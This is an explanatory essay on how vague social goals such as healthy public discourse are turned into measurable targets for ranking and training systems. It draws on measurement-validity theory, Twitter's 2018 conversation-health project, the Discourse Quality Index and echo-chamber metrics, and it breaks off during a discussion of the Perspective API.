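# Turning vague social concepts such as healthy public discourse into measurable targets for machine learning

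## What does it mean to turn a vague social concept into a target for a machine?

A machine learning program that orders a social media feed needs a score for every post, and one that learns to write needs a score for what it has written. But much of what people want from these programs, such as fair decisions, helpful answers and healthy public debate, has no obvious numerical measure. To turn one of these goals into something a computer can calculate, someone has to choose a definition and then a way to measure it, and both choices shape what the finished system does.

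In 2018 Twitter committed to improving the health of public conversation and publicly asked outside experts to help define and measure it. Its rough idea was that debate and critical thinking would count in favour of health, while abuse, spam and manipulation would count against it. It also pointed to four indicators from Cortico, a non-profit research organisation: shared attention, shared reality, variety of opinion and receptivity. Twitter picked two projects from more than 230 proposals, according to Axios' *Twitter unveils projects to measure "conversation health"* (2018). Roy, Yi and Stevens (2018) had announced Cortico's indicators as work in progress in *Measuring The Health of Our Public Conversations*, but in 2023 Cortico added a note to the post explaining that it had never worked on the metrics and had turned to developing alternatives to social media.

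Suppose an engineer's company wants its feed to support healthy discussion. The ranking software can take one more number per post, and she has to supply it.

### What the number does

A ranking system takes the posts that a user might see, calculates a score for each and shows them from the highest score down. The score is commonly a weighted sum. A simple version might be

score = a × P(like) + b × P(reply) + c × H

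where P(like) and P(reply) are the predicted chances that the user will like or answer the post, H is the engineer's health score, and a, b and c are weights that the company sets. With c at zero, H changes nothing. With c very large, little else matters.

An objective function is the number that engineers build or train a system to make as large as possible. For a feed with ten visible places it could be the total score of the ten posts on show, and sorting by score is just the way to get the largest total. Systems that learn from data have an objective as well. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, write it as a function Φ(w), where w stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and Φ might be the model's average error on a set of examples. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeats one small correction many times:

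w(next) = w(now) − α ∇Φ(w(now))

The gradient ∇Φ points in the direction the error rises fastest, so the method takes a step of size α in the opposite direction. Hardt and Recht minimize an error, which is equivalent to maximizing a reward, as other people do, with the sign flipped.

A language model is one such system. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it produces text by making that prediction over and over. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. The engineer could fine-tune a language model to estimate H for each post. She could also fine-tune one to write replies, with H as the reward, and then H would affect what a machine writes as well as which human posts people see.

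### Four levels between the wish and the score

Political scientists had faced the same difficulty when they tried to score countries for democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides the work into four levels, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the evaluation of generative AI. The top level is the background concept, the loose family of meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the construct, one explicit definition chosen from that family (both papers call it the "systematized concept"). The third is the measurement instrument, the procedure that produces the scores, such as a survey, a codebook for human raters or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). The fourth is the scores themselves.

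Turning a vague concept into scores takes three steps. Systematisation narrows the background concept to a construct, operationalisation turns the construct into an instrument, and application runs the instrument on actual cases. Wallach and colleagues add a fourth activity, interrogation, which checks whether the scores can be trusted.

Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The phrase covers every possible group and many kinds of insult, so a team might first choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a definition based on dehumanising or offensive associations. This is still too loose to count, so the team uses the research literature to list particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes a variable that records how often it occurs in a text, and the sum of these counts is the extent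 of demeaning text. These steps only define the concept. Operationalisation begins when the team decides who will do the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know how it feels to be demeaned, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. To apply the measure, the team then needs a sample of texts and must decide which larger population the sample represents.

Many teams take the shorter route of using a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the thing they want to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. In its simplest form, this proxy sets status = recorded income, which assumes that income captures status and that the record captures income. The first assumption ignores wealth, education and occupation. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system,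 according to a Human Rights Watch case cited in the paper. The system totalled wages over a rolling one-month period, so someone whose monthly £1,000 arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April could be recorded as earning £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so each crowdworker has to decide alone whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts. As a result, it is hard to know what the tests' scores measure.

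### "Respectful disagreement", scored by two teams

Suppose the engineer decides that one part of healthy discussion is respectful disagreement, and asks two teams to score it from 0 to 10.

The courtesy team defines it as rejecting a claim while following the norms of politeness. The team starts each post at 5, adds a point for every courtesy and subtracts two for every rude word. *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of constructive disagreement online, is a precedent for this measure. Its models predict how a disagreement turns out, using features that include greetings, apologies, "please" and automatic toxicity scores.

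The reasons team defines respectful disagreement as acknowledging what the other person claimed and giving a reason against it. The team can cite "mutual recognition," a metric that researchers developed for Twitter, which MilaNLP's *Twitter Healthy Conversations* describes as the extent to which people on opposing sides acknowledge and engage with rival claims. Similarly, the codebook in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) counts calling someone a racist as constructive only if a reasoned argument supports the charge. The team's trained readers give five points for acknowledging the rival claim and five for giving a reason against it.

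A user writes that closing a street to cars will ruin its shops. One reply reads, "Rubbish. The furniture shop may lose customers, as you say, but four in five shoppers come on foot, so your damn parking spaces aren't keeping the street alive." Another reads, "Hi, thanks for posting. Sorry, I disagree. Please have a lovely day."

| Level | Courtesy team | Reasons team |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Whatever people mean by "respectful disagreement" | The same |
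| Construct | Rejecting a claim politely | Acknowledging a claim and giving a reason against it |
| Instrument | Start at 5, +1 per courtesy, −2 per rude word | Readers give 5 points for acknowledgement, 5 for a reason |
| Score of the blunt reply | 1 | 10 |
| Score of the courteous reply | 9 | 0 |

If H carries enough weight in the feed, one team's score will put the blunt reply at the bottom and the other's will put it at the top, though neither team has been careless. The literature review in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) supports the courtesy team, noting that gratitude, greetings and deference often appear in constructive discussion, although most of the evidence on such features comes from Western media outlets. The other team has support from the researchers Twitter chose, who, according to Axios, held that uncivil speech can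 serve important functions in politics and that the threat to democracy comes from intolerance such as hate speech and racism. The same literature review also cites a definition of constructive deliberation as finding common ground and proposing new solutions. A third team using that definition would probably mark both replies down.

Researchers have split in much the same way over real posts. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), an analysis of Wikipedia's debates over which articles to delete, describes an earlier classifier for Usenet discussion groups that treated both disagreement and insults as signs of a negative attitude. The Wikipedia researchers regarded disagreement, such as "I don't think that's right", as a legitimate part of discussion and labelled it constructive unless it contained personal attacks or the like.

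### Is the definition wrong, or the instrument?

Two teams that disagree about a score may disagree about whether it fits the definition being used, or about the definition itself. Adcock and Collier illustrate this with Mexico before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidential election and handed over power. Suppose an index gives the country 5 out of 10 for democracy and a critic objects. The critic may think the score doesn't fit the study's own definition of democracy, or may accept the scoring but think the definition omits something democracy ought to include. Adcock and Collier treat only the first complaint as a question of measurement.

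The courtesy team and the reasons team disagree about the definition, and collecting more posts will not settle the disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach call such disputes debates about values and want them held openly, because the people a system affects most have little access to value choices hidden in its mathematics. Hate speech is a current example. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) contrast a definition as speech that promotes violence with one as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A sneering post that calls for no violence can count as hate speech under the second definition but not the first.

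People can also agree on a definition but disagree about the instrument used to measure it. Someone on the courtesy team could accept its definition and still object that the blunt reply should not have lost two points for "damn", because the word was aimed at parking spaces, not at a person. The reasons team would have a different problem if it replaced its readers with a program that searches for phrases such as "as you say", because people also write them sarcastically. Under the 2026 codebook, coders judge agreement by intent, so ironic agreement counts as disagreement. A phrase-matching program has no such rule, so it would count ironic agreement as real agreement even though the definition had not changed.

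Keeping the two arguments apart lets people who can't program debate the definition. Wallach and colleagues imagine members of the groups in their example pointing out that the list had missed the pattern of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". The arguments are harder to separate in practice, and Wallach and colleagues concede that teams often revise their definitions because of cost and feasibility. If the readers on the reasons team are too expensive, the team may settle for a definition that a cheap program can handle, changing what "respectful" means on the platform to fit the budget.

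### Why this is an alignment problem

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The gap between a concept and its score is an alignment problem because each correction in gradient descent depends only on Φ. The manager's wish for healthy discussion affects the parameters only through whatever part of it the engineer managed to write into the objective.

Hardt and Recht, discussing a practitioner who wants to classify text as toxic, point out that more data only makes a model better at reproducing a flawed target. If the courtesy team collects ten million labels instead of ten thousand, its classifier will predict the team's labels more accurately and push down the reply about the furniture shop more reliably. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) describes a hiring tool that uses past salary as a proxy for employee quality. Such a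 tool could work exactly as specified and still carry existing pay gaps between men and women into its judgements of quality.

An engineer could ask a current language model to score respectful disagreement, since these models arguably have a fair grasp of what people mean by it. This may well work better than counting rude words, but it leaves the choice of construct to the model, with no written definition that people can dispute. The scores also still need checking, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same measurement theory to language models used as judges. A model's grasp of the ordinary meaning doesn't protect it in training either. If the reward is the courtesy team's number, fine-tuning pushes the model toward greetings and thanks, regardless of how well it could describe respect.

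### Measuring to study and measuring to optimise

The Hill's *Twitter puts out call for ideas to improve 'health' of platform* quotes Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, as writing, "If you want to improve something, you have to be able to measure it." That is reasonable, but a number good enough to describe a conversation may not be good enough to guide changes to it.

A researcher who scores countries can fix the measure after seeing an odd result. Adcock and Collier describe how some civilian governments in Central and South America were scored as democratic because they had held elections, although the military kept control of whole areas of policy. Scholars amended the definition to require that an elected government have real power to govern. The early scores were misleading, but they had not changed how those countries were governed. A feed uses each score immediately to decide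 what to show, so by the time an engineer notices a mistake, users have already seen some posts and missed others because of it.

Errors also behave differently when scores are used to choose posts rather than to calculate an average. Jacobs and Wallach start from the example of measuring height with a ruler, where each reading equals the true height plus a random error. If the ruler has no systematic bias, the average of many readings converges on the true height. Errors can cancel out in the same way when health scores are averaged over a million posts. A feed, however, shows the posts with the highest scores. If it picks the top ten from a thousand equally respectful posts, whose scores differ only by error, it picks the ten with the largest errors in their favour.

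People can also change what they report or write when a measure affects them. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites, where men and women both overstated their height, men more often and by more. Height is easy to measure, but people still misreported it when it affected how they came across to strangers. Writers who learn that thanks and apologies raise a post's score have a similar reason to add them. Jacobs connects this feedback to "washback", the educators' word for teaching to the test, and to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

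Even an accurate score can do harm when it is used to control a system's output as well as to measure it. Wallach and colleagues consider a company that uses its count of demeaning text to suppress such text. The count measures how often the company's system produces certain phrases, but a filter based on it could block the answer to a disabled user who has asked for help writing about the insults she has lived with.

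## What is healthy public discourse, and can its parts be listed?

Political theorists disagree about healthy discussion as a whole, whereas the courtesy team and the reasons team disagreed about only one small part of it. What belongs on a list of things to measure depends on the points the theorists dispute.

### Three accounts of good public argument

Deliberative theorists think political decisions should come from an exchange of reasons, not just from counting votes. The best-known version comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) draws six rules from his work. Every competent person may take part and raise any claim. Speakers should justify their claims, consider the common good, and respect other groups and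 opposing arguments. They should also look for a consensus, or at least a compromise that both sides can accept, and say what they really think. Habermas accepts that most real debates fall far short of this.

The liberal account starts from free exchange and tolerance. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion also harms the people who reject it. The opinion may be right, or partly right, and even if it is wrong, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite. Mill opposed a ban on heated language, partly because people who hold the prevailing opinion tend to complain about such language only when their critics use it. He thought misrepresenting an opponent's view was worse than using heated language.

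Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, defends an agonistic account of democracy, named after the Greek word for a contest. She thinks that conflict between groups is permanent and that every consensus excludes someone, however reasonable it looks to those who share it. In her view, democracy should turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries are committed to liberty and equality but disagree about what those values require. Mouffe wants strong feeling to have a place in politics, and she warns that voters who see no real choice between the main parties will put their passion into more hostile causes.

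### One angry post

Suppose a resident writes this about the closed street from the earlier example:

"You shut the street to cars without asking one disabled resident. My mother can't walk to the clinic from the new parking bays, so she has missed two appointments. Spare me the lecture on clean air. Every councillor who voted for this is a coward. Reopen it, or we'll vote you out in May."

A follower of Habermas would credit the writer with giving a real reason, and one that concerns people who would find it hard to cope. The same reader would object to the word "coward", the dismissive remark about clean air, and the failure to offer a compromise, such as permits for disabled drivers.

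A liberal would have few objections, since citizens should be free to abuse their councillors in public. The liberal would mainly ask whether the councillors and the cyclists can reply. This is little help to the engineer, because deciding to tolerate a post doesn't determine where it should rank in a feed.

Mouffe's followers would probably like the post best. The writer takes a side and takes the dispute to an election, which is how one treats an adversary. They would have objected if the post had demanded that the councillors be barred from standing again. They might also distrust the permit scheme, since it could turn a conflict over who the street is for into an administrative matter.

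### Why more data will not settle it

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas that produce such disputes "essentially contested concepts". His examples included democracy, social justice and art. People use these concepts as praise, and what they praise has several parts that they can rank in different orders. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie imagined a sport with no points, in which the champion is the team that plays best. Each team has its own style, and its supporters insist that this is how the game should be played. They could watch many more matches together and still disagree about which team is champion.

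Researchers can still use data to answer many questions within such a dispute. Rebekah Tromble, the political scientist who led one of the two teams that Twitter chose in 2018, told Wood (2019), in *Twitter hires social scientists to help figure out our conversation problem*, that meeting a wider range of views entrenches some people's existing views. She said this may be good, because it mobilises people to take part in politics, and bad, because it increases polarisation. A larger study could estimate both effects more precisely, but somebody would still have to decide how much polarisation to accept in return for a given increase in participation.

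Gallie did not think this made the arguments pointless, since people can give each other good reasons to change sides. But anyone who has to measure healthy discourse now must adopt one account or combine several, and who has the right to make that choice is also a political question.

### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen and colleagues turned Habermas's rules into the Discourse Quality Index, a codebook for debates. They considered covering every theory of deliberation but decided against it, because the theories don't all fit together and the result would be too complicated to use. Three of the four researchers later co-wrote Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues (2010), *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy*, on the competing theories and their blind spots.

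Coders divide a debate into speeches and look for demands, which are proposals about what should or shouldn't be decided. They ignore the rest of the speech. They code each speech that contains a demand in seven categories. The last column below applies the rules to the angry post.

| Category | Codes | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 interrupted; 1 able to speak normally | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason; 1 a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2 one complete link; 3 two or more | 2 |
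| Content of justification | 0 group interests; 1 neutral; 2a greatest good of the greatest number; 2b help for the least advantaged | 0 and 2b |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 only negative remarks; 1 no explicit remarks either way; 2 at least one positive remark | 1 |
| Respect for other people's demands | As above | 0 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 ignored; 1 mentioned but degraded; 2 mentioned neutrally; 3 valued | 1 |
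| Constructive politics | 0 no compromise; 1 a compromise that belongs to another agenda; 2 a compromise on the matter at hand | 0 |

Two of the index's developers separately used it to code the 56 speeches containing demands in a February 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. This slightly overstates their agreement, because on three of the nine judgements per speech, every speech got the same code (nobody offered a compromise, for example). Without those three, agreement was about 87%. On the level of justification, which is central to Habermas's theory, it was 73%.

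Each speech gets a single score, the sum of the codes that rise and fall together. Three items never varied in this debate, so they added no information. Respect for other people's demands tended to fall as the other codes rose, although only nine speeches had all the codes needed for that comparison. The paper offers Britain's competitive party system and the recent election as possible explanations. The final short index adds the scores for justification and respect for groups, plus one point for mentioning the common good, for a maximum of 6.

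The angry post would score 4 on this index, close to the debate's average of 3.98 per speech, because the short index omits nearly all the measures on which anger would lower its score. A longer version in the same paper includes respect for counterarguments. On that version, the post would score 5 out of 9, compared with an average of 6.6 for the ten speeches that qualified. The authors expect the usable combination of measures to vary from debate to debate, so an engineer couldn't simply copy theirs. Researchers have also not established threshold values for high and low deliberative quality, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out.

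The index omits parts of Habermas's theory. It leaves out authenticity, the rule that speakers mean what they say, because coders can't see a speaker's true preferences. Its developers acknowledge that it also ignores tone of voice, the substance of an argument, and citizens who never get to take part. It has no category for humour either, although one of Habermas's critics thinks humour can open up a debate. When a Conservative MP asked whether abolishing "woman-free zones" should mean creating "man-free zones", the coders recorded disrespect.

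The authors also deliberately left out politeness, and warn researchers to take extreme care before adding it. They argue that codes of conduct often belong to the institution, so following them is little evidence of genuine respect. For example, an MP may call a colleague "the hon. Gentleman" while despising him. The courtesy team's count of greetings and thanks has the same problem.

### Cortico's four indicators

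The Discourse Quality Index scores one speech at a time, whereas Cortico's indicators describe a whole population of speakers. Roy and colleagues phrase each indicator as a question. Is there overlap in what people are talking about (shared attention)? Are they using the same facts (shared reality)? Do they encounter different opinions grounded in those facts (variety)? Are they open, civil and listening (receptivity)?

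Jack Dorsey explained how Twitter understood these in an interview whose transcript is on Amara. Shared attention would be the degree to which a conversation stays on the same topic. That can be counted, but a high score may only mean that a scandal has displaced other topics. Shared reality would be the percentage of the conversation that shares the same facts, "not whether those facts are truthful or not". If everyone arguing about the street wrongly believed that the clinic had closed, they would still score high on shared reality. Variety would show whether people get a range of opinions or hear only their own side in an echo chamber, but counting opinions doesn't show whether anyone considered them.

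Dorsey said Twitter had made the most progress on receptivity because it already had a toxicity model that estimated whether a person was likely to walk away from a conversation. But the absence of toxicity captures only a small part of "listening to different opinions", since two people who politely ignore each other would also meet that standard.

Dorsey also said that the conversation gets healthier as all four indicators rise, but that raising one might lower another, because more variety of perspective could mean less shared reality. Cardiff University's *Good Conversation* (2019), a philosopher's critique of the scheme, develops this tension using a model from linguistics in which a conversation is a joint attempt to answer a question, starting from claims that everyone takes for granted. Shared attention and shared reality roughly measure how well that attempt is going. But people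 with different backgrounds often learn most from each other when they have little in common to start from, and their conversations would score high on variety and receptivity but low on shared attention and shared reality. It suggests that a conversation can't plausibly be good in both ways at once. If that is right, adding up the four indicators hides a choice between two kinds of discussion.

The critique also includes a practical objection to scoring shared attention. Several hundred users will talk about different things, some about politics and others about Doctor Who or ultra-running. They would get a lower score for this, even though there is nothing wrong with their discourse.

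### What became of Twitter's project

When Dorsey announced the plan in March 2018, he committed Twitter to a "rigorous and independently vetted set of metrics" and to publishing the results (quoted in The Next Web). Some people doubted him. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said members of Twitter's own trust and safety council had told her privately that the company didn't listen to them (Vanian, 2018, *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Wants the Public's Help In Measuring Twitter's 'Health'*).

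In its call for proposals, Twitter offered winners funding, access to public data and collaboration with its staff. One winning team, led by the Oxford psychologist Miles Hewstone, studied prejudice between groups. According to Twitter, the team planned to adapt programs that detect positive sentiment, cooperative emotion and reasoning from several perspectives, all of which earlier research had linked to lower prejudice.

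The Oxford team never got to build it. It had dropped out by March 2019 because it could not agree with Twitter on how it would receive the data, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Silicon Valley's Stonewalling* (2019). In December 2019 a Twitter spokesman confirmed that Tromble's team had received no data either. The researchers could not get even anonymised data, as Twitter was wary of another scandal like Cambridge Analytica, in which an academic passed Facebook users' data to a political consultancy.

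Tromble's team continued its work and eventually collected tweets through Twitter's data feeds. Bocconi University's *Devising Metrics for Assessing Echo Chambers, Incivility, and Intolerance on Twitter* lists the grant as running from 2019 to 2021. The team had planned four metrics: mutual recognition, diversity of perspectives, incivility and intolerance. Mutual recognition, which the reasons team borrowed earlier, concerns whether opponents engage with each other's claims. According to MilaNLP, diversity of perspectives covers the range of claims on the platform, how likely users are to come across unfamiliar ones, and how polarised the debate is.

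Tromble told Wood that the metrics would describe large conversations on a topic, not pick out individual tweets for removal, and that her team had no part in Twitter's discussions about how to use them. Two papers, published in 2022 and 2023, acknowledge a gift from Twitter and apply parts of the scheme to real tweets. Neither describes Twitter using the metrics to run or change its service. In 2023 the company ended the free academic access that the second paper relied on, which makes the work hard for outsiders to repeat.

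### Rude or intolerant?

The team's most useful idea is probably the distinction between incivility and intolerance, which comes from the work of team member Patricia Rossini. Incivility breaks the norms of polite speech. Intolerance attacks people's equal standing or freedom, often because of their race, religion or gender. Tromble told Wood that swearing, and to some degree name-calling, may help a person be heard.

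Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, turned the distinction into labels. Ten trained students read just over 40,000 British and American tweets about immigration and marked four kinds of incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two kinds of intolerance (discrimination and hostility). They discussed every disagreement until they all agreed on the labels. Discrimination was the most common label, on 10,437 tweets, against 4,074 for profanity. These counts don't measure how common discrimination is on Twitter, because the researchers used a toxicity score to find extra examples for about 60% of the sample.

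Under this scheme the angry post is uncivil, since "coward" is an insult, but it isn't intolerant. The reply "With respect, people who were born abroad should have no say in how we use our street" contains no rude words but would count as discrimination. The courtesy team would prefer this reply to the angry post. A liberal who tolerates both posts can still recognise the difference between them, and Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies is nearly the same.

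Telling impolite speech from intolerant speech is harder for a machine than matching a list of swear words. *Detecting Multidimensional Political Incivility on Social Media* (2023) notes that impolite speech is typically explicit, while recognising intolerance often takes social understanding. Bianchi and colleagues trained language models on their labels, and the best reached an average score of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The students had used separate labels for hateful speech, dehumanisation, threats or harassment, and threats to democracy, but each was too rare to train on, so the researchers merged all four into "hostility". As a result, the models did not learn a separate label for speech that threatens democracy, which the project had set out to find.

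### Representation and Fragmentation

In the team's other paper, *Beyond Digital "Echo Chambers"*, Hada, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues (2023) criticise most research on echo chambers for looking at whom users follow and leaving out the views they encounter. They studied replies on immigration and, as a less political comparison, daylight saving time. Trained students and then a language model sorted each tweet into one of four types: irrelevant, relevant with no viewpoint, a claim that the topic causes a problem, or a counterclaim defending it.

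Fragmentation is a score for each user. A user "meets" a viewpoint by replying to it or by getting it in a reply. For each user the researchers make a list of four numbers, x, that records how often the user met each type of tweet. They compare the lists with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. With U users in the conversation, the score for user u is

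Fragmentation(u) = 1 − (1/(U − 1)) × Σ cos(x_u, x_v)

where the sum runs over every other user v. If Alice attacks immigration and Bob replies in its defence, Alice has met only Bob's view and Bob only Alice's. Their lists have nothing in common, so both score 1. If Bob agrees with her, both score 0.

Representation is a score for each conversation. It compares P, the shares of the four types of tweet in that conversation, with Q, their shares in all conversations on the topic. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

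KL(P, Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

The researchers divide the result by the largest value in the data. A score of 0 means the conversation mirrors the topic as a whole, and a score near 1 means it is very unusual.

Hada and colleagues warn that the Fragmentation and Representation scores diagnose an echo chamber only when read together. Fragmentation measures how much users' experiences differ from each other. If everyone in a conversation saw both sides equally often, their lists would match and each person would score 0, the same as if everyone had seen the same single side. On a platform that leans one way overall, a conversation with the same lean gets a perfect Representation score of 0.

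In the immigration conversations, nearly 70% of users had Fragmentation scores between 0 and 0.05, compared with just over 40% for daylight saving time. More than 60% of immigration conversations had Representation scores in the same range, compared with just over 20% for daylight saving time. So most people talking about immigration saw the same mix of tweets as everyone else, and that mix had more attacks on immigration than defences of it.

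Among replies that took a side, 77% of replies to anti-immigration claims were also anti-immigration, as were 51% of replies to pro-immigration claims. For daylight saving time, 62% of replies to complaints were also complaints, as were 38% of replies to its defenders. The researchers conclude that anti-immigration views largely go unchallenged while support for immigration gets regular pushback.

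Supporters of immigration met so much opposition partly because they were outnumbered. About two thirds of all the claims about immigration were attacks on it, so if people had replied without regard to the view in front of them, about two thirds of the replies to either side would have been attacks too. Each side actually drew more agreement than that. The data is also incomplete, because deleted and private tweets had broken 63% of the immigration conversations into disconnected pieces, compared with 18% of those about the clocks.

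The researchers consider the same imbalance worse on some topics than on others. They say that people who complain about the clocks and never hear a defence of them do democracy no harm, while one-sided talk about immigration is a reason for concern. That judgement is sensible, but it comes from a theory of democracy, not from either score.

### "More than 99.99%" healthy

By 2023 the company had new owners, was about to be renamed X, and had its own figure for healthy content. X's *Freedom of Speech Not Reach* (2023) announced that more than 99.99% of post impressions (times a post appears to a user) came from "healthy content, or content that does not violate our rules". Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive, gave the figure as 99.9% in a television interview. According to htxt, the interviewer asked how she defined healthy and whether it included pornography and conspiracy theories. Yaccarino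 answered that posts which are "lawful, but awful" are extraordinarily difficult to see.

The company's own wording implies a simple definition:

health = 1 − (impressions of rule-breaking posts / all impressions)

Under this formula, a post is healthy if it breaks no rule. The angry post passes, and so does the polite reply about people born abroad, unless a rule forbids it. A feed with no politics could score 100%. In 2018 Twitter said that debate and critical thinking would count towards health, but this formula measures neither.

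*How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"* is a response from the team behind the Neely Social Media Index, a regular survey of American adults. In the survey, 23% of Twitter users said that in a four-week period they had seen content they believed could increase hate, fear or anger between groups. Their examples included misogyny, "constant arguing between people" and tweets that paint every question as good against evil. The team thinks most of this content breaks no rule and that companies shouldn't remove it, since people should be free to be mean and angry. They want companies to ask why users report seeing more of it on Twitter than elsewhere. The survey is also a flawed measure of health, because a user who finds any argument upsetting will report even a good one.

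Both figures can be true. Someone who sees 100 posts a day sees 2,800 in four weeks. If one impression in 10,000 breaks the rules, and violations are spread at random, about a quarter of such users will see at least one, not counting anything that the rules allow. Outsiders can't check the company's figure without access to its data, as Social Media Today pointed out. The company also writes the rules, so it could raise the figure by removing a rule.

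## How can one tell whether a measure captures the concept?

Social scientists assess a measure's reliability and construct validity separately. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same score. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores reflect the construct researchers set out to measure. X could publish the same 99.99% figure every month and still know very little about healthy discussion.

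### Agreeing about the wrong thing

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate unreliability with Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Good teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the fault was probably in the model. But a score may also change because the thing it measures has changed. The argument about the closed street, for example, could really turn nastier before an election. An engineer can rule this out by scoring the same batch of old posts twice.

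When people do the scoring, researchers usually give the same items to two or more raters and report how often they agree. Suppose the courtesy team asks Ana and Ben to mark 20 replies as respectful or not, and its guide tells them to look for rude words. Ana marks 10 replies as respectful. Ben agrees with her on 19 of the 20 and marks the other one as respectful too, giving him 11. Some of this agreement could be luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

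kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people marking at random in these proportions would agree half the time (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45). Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9, which most researchers would be very pleased with.

Suppose the platform wanted what the reasons team wanted, which was replies that acknowledge the other person's claim and give a reason against it. Four of the 10 replies Ana rated respectful do this, and so do six of the 10 she marked down. By that definition she was right about 8 replies out of 20, fewer than the 10 she could expect to get right by guessing at random. More training could bring Ana and Ben to perfect agreement without improving this result, because they would still be using a guide written for the wrong concept.

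### Six tests of validity

For Jacobs and Wallach, validity is a matter of degree, and researchers support it with several kinds of evidence. The table lists the main tests, each with a question the engineer could ask about a discourse score.

| Test | What it checks | Question for a discourse measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the scores look plausible | Do the ten top-scoring threads seem healthy to people who read them? |
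| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Does the score cover listening, or only the absence of insults? |
| Convergent validity | Whether the scores agree with sound measures of the same construct | Do trained coders also prefer the threads that score well? |
| Discriminant validity | Whether the scores track something else | Does the score fall if a writer makes the same argument in another dialect? |
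| Predictive validity | Whether the scores predict related facts outside the measure | Can people from high-scoring threads describe their opponents' views more accurately a week later? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores | Whose posts disappear from view when the feed ranks by this score? |

Face validity is a weak test. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares it to testing a null hypothesis, because an absurd result is enough to reject a measure but a plausible one doesn't prove it valid. Content validity is hard to establish for a contested concept because no measure can cover every version of it. Jacobs and Wallach therefore ask only for a clear statement of which version the measure covers. Content validity also depends on how the measure's parts fit together, which was the problem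 with adding up Cortico's four indicators.

Convergent validity can mislead because two measures with the same flaw will agree. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, counts arrests as if they were crimes. Its scores would probably match those of other programs that do the same, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Several American health care programs choose patients for extra care by using the predicted cost of their treatment as a proxy for how much care they need. This proxy failed two of the tests. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach describe, found that only 18% of the patients one program picked were Black, although the country's racial health disparities might lead one to expect the opposite pattern (a failure of discriminant validity). Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also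 differed in their actual health (a failure of predictive validity). Unequal access to care had led to unequal spending on patients with the same needs. The usual accuracy test in machine learning compares predictions with labels that the model has not seen. It would have missed the problem because it would have checked only the predicted costs.

Jacobs and Wallach list a seventh test, hypothesis validity, which checks whether the scores support what researchers already believe about the construct, but they admit it overlaps with predictive validity. An accurate score can still do harm, so consequential validity, unlike the others, is perhaps better understood as a test of whether to use a measure than of whether the measure is right.

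Wallach and colleagues add that researchers have to repeat these checks whenever they use an instrument in a new setting. Skipping them can cause problems, as the most widely used measure of bad online discussion shows.

### Perspective, and the difference between "and" and "or"

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the Perspective API in 2017. Other programs can send it a comment over the internet and receive a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for related attributes such as insults and threats. Jigsaw later added experimental "bridging" attributes for constructive qualities. News sites including the New York Times used Perspective to help moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

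Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API. Researchers tested it as a classifier in 83 of them and used it to grade language models in 61, to measure online discussion in 50 and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques.

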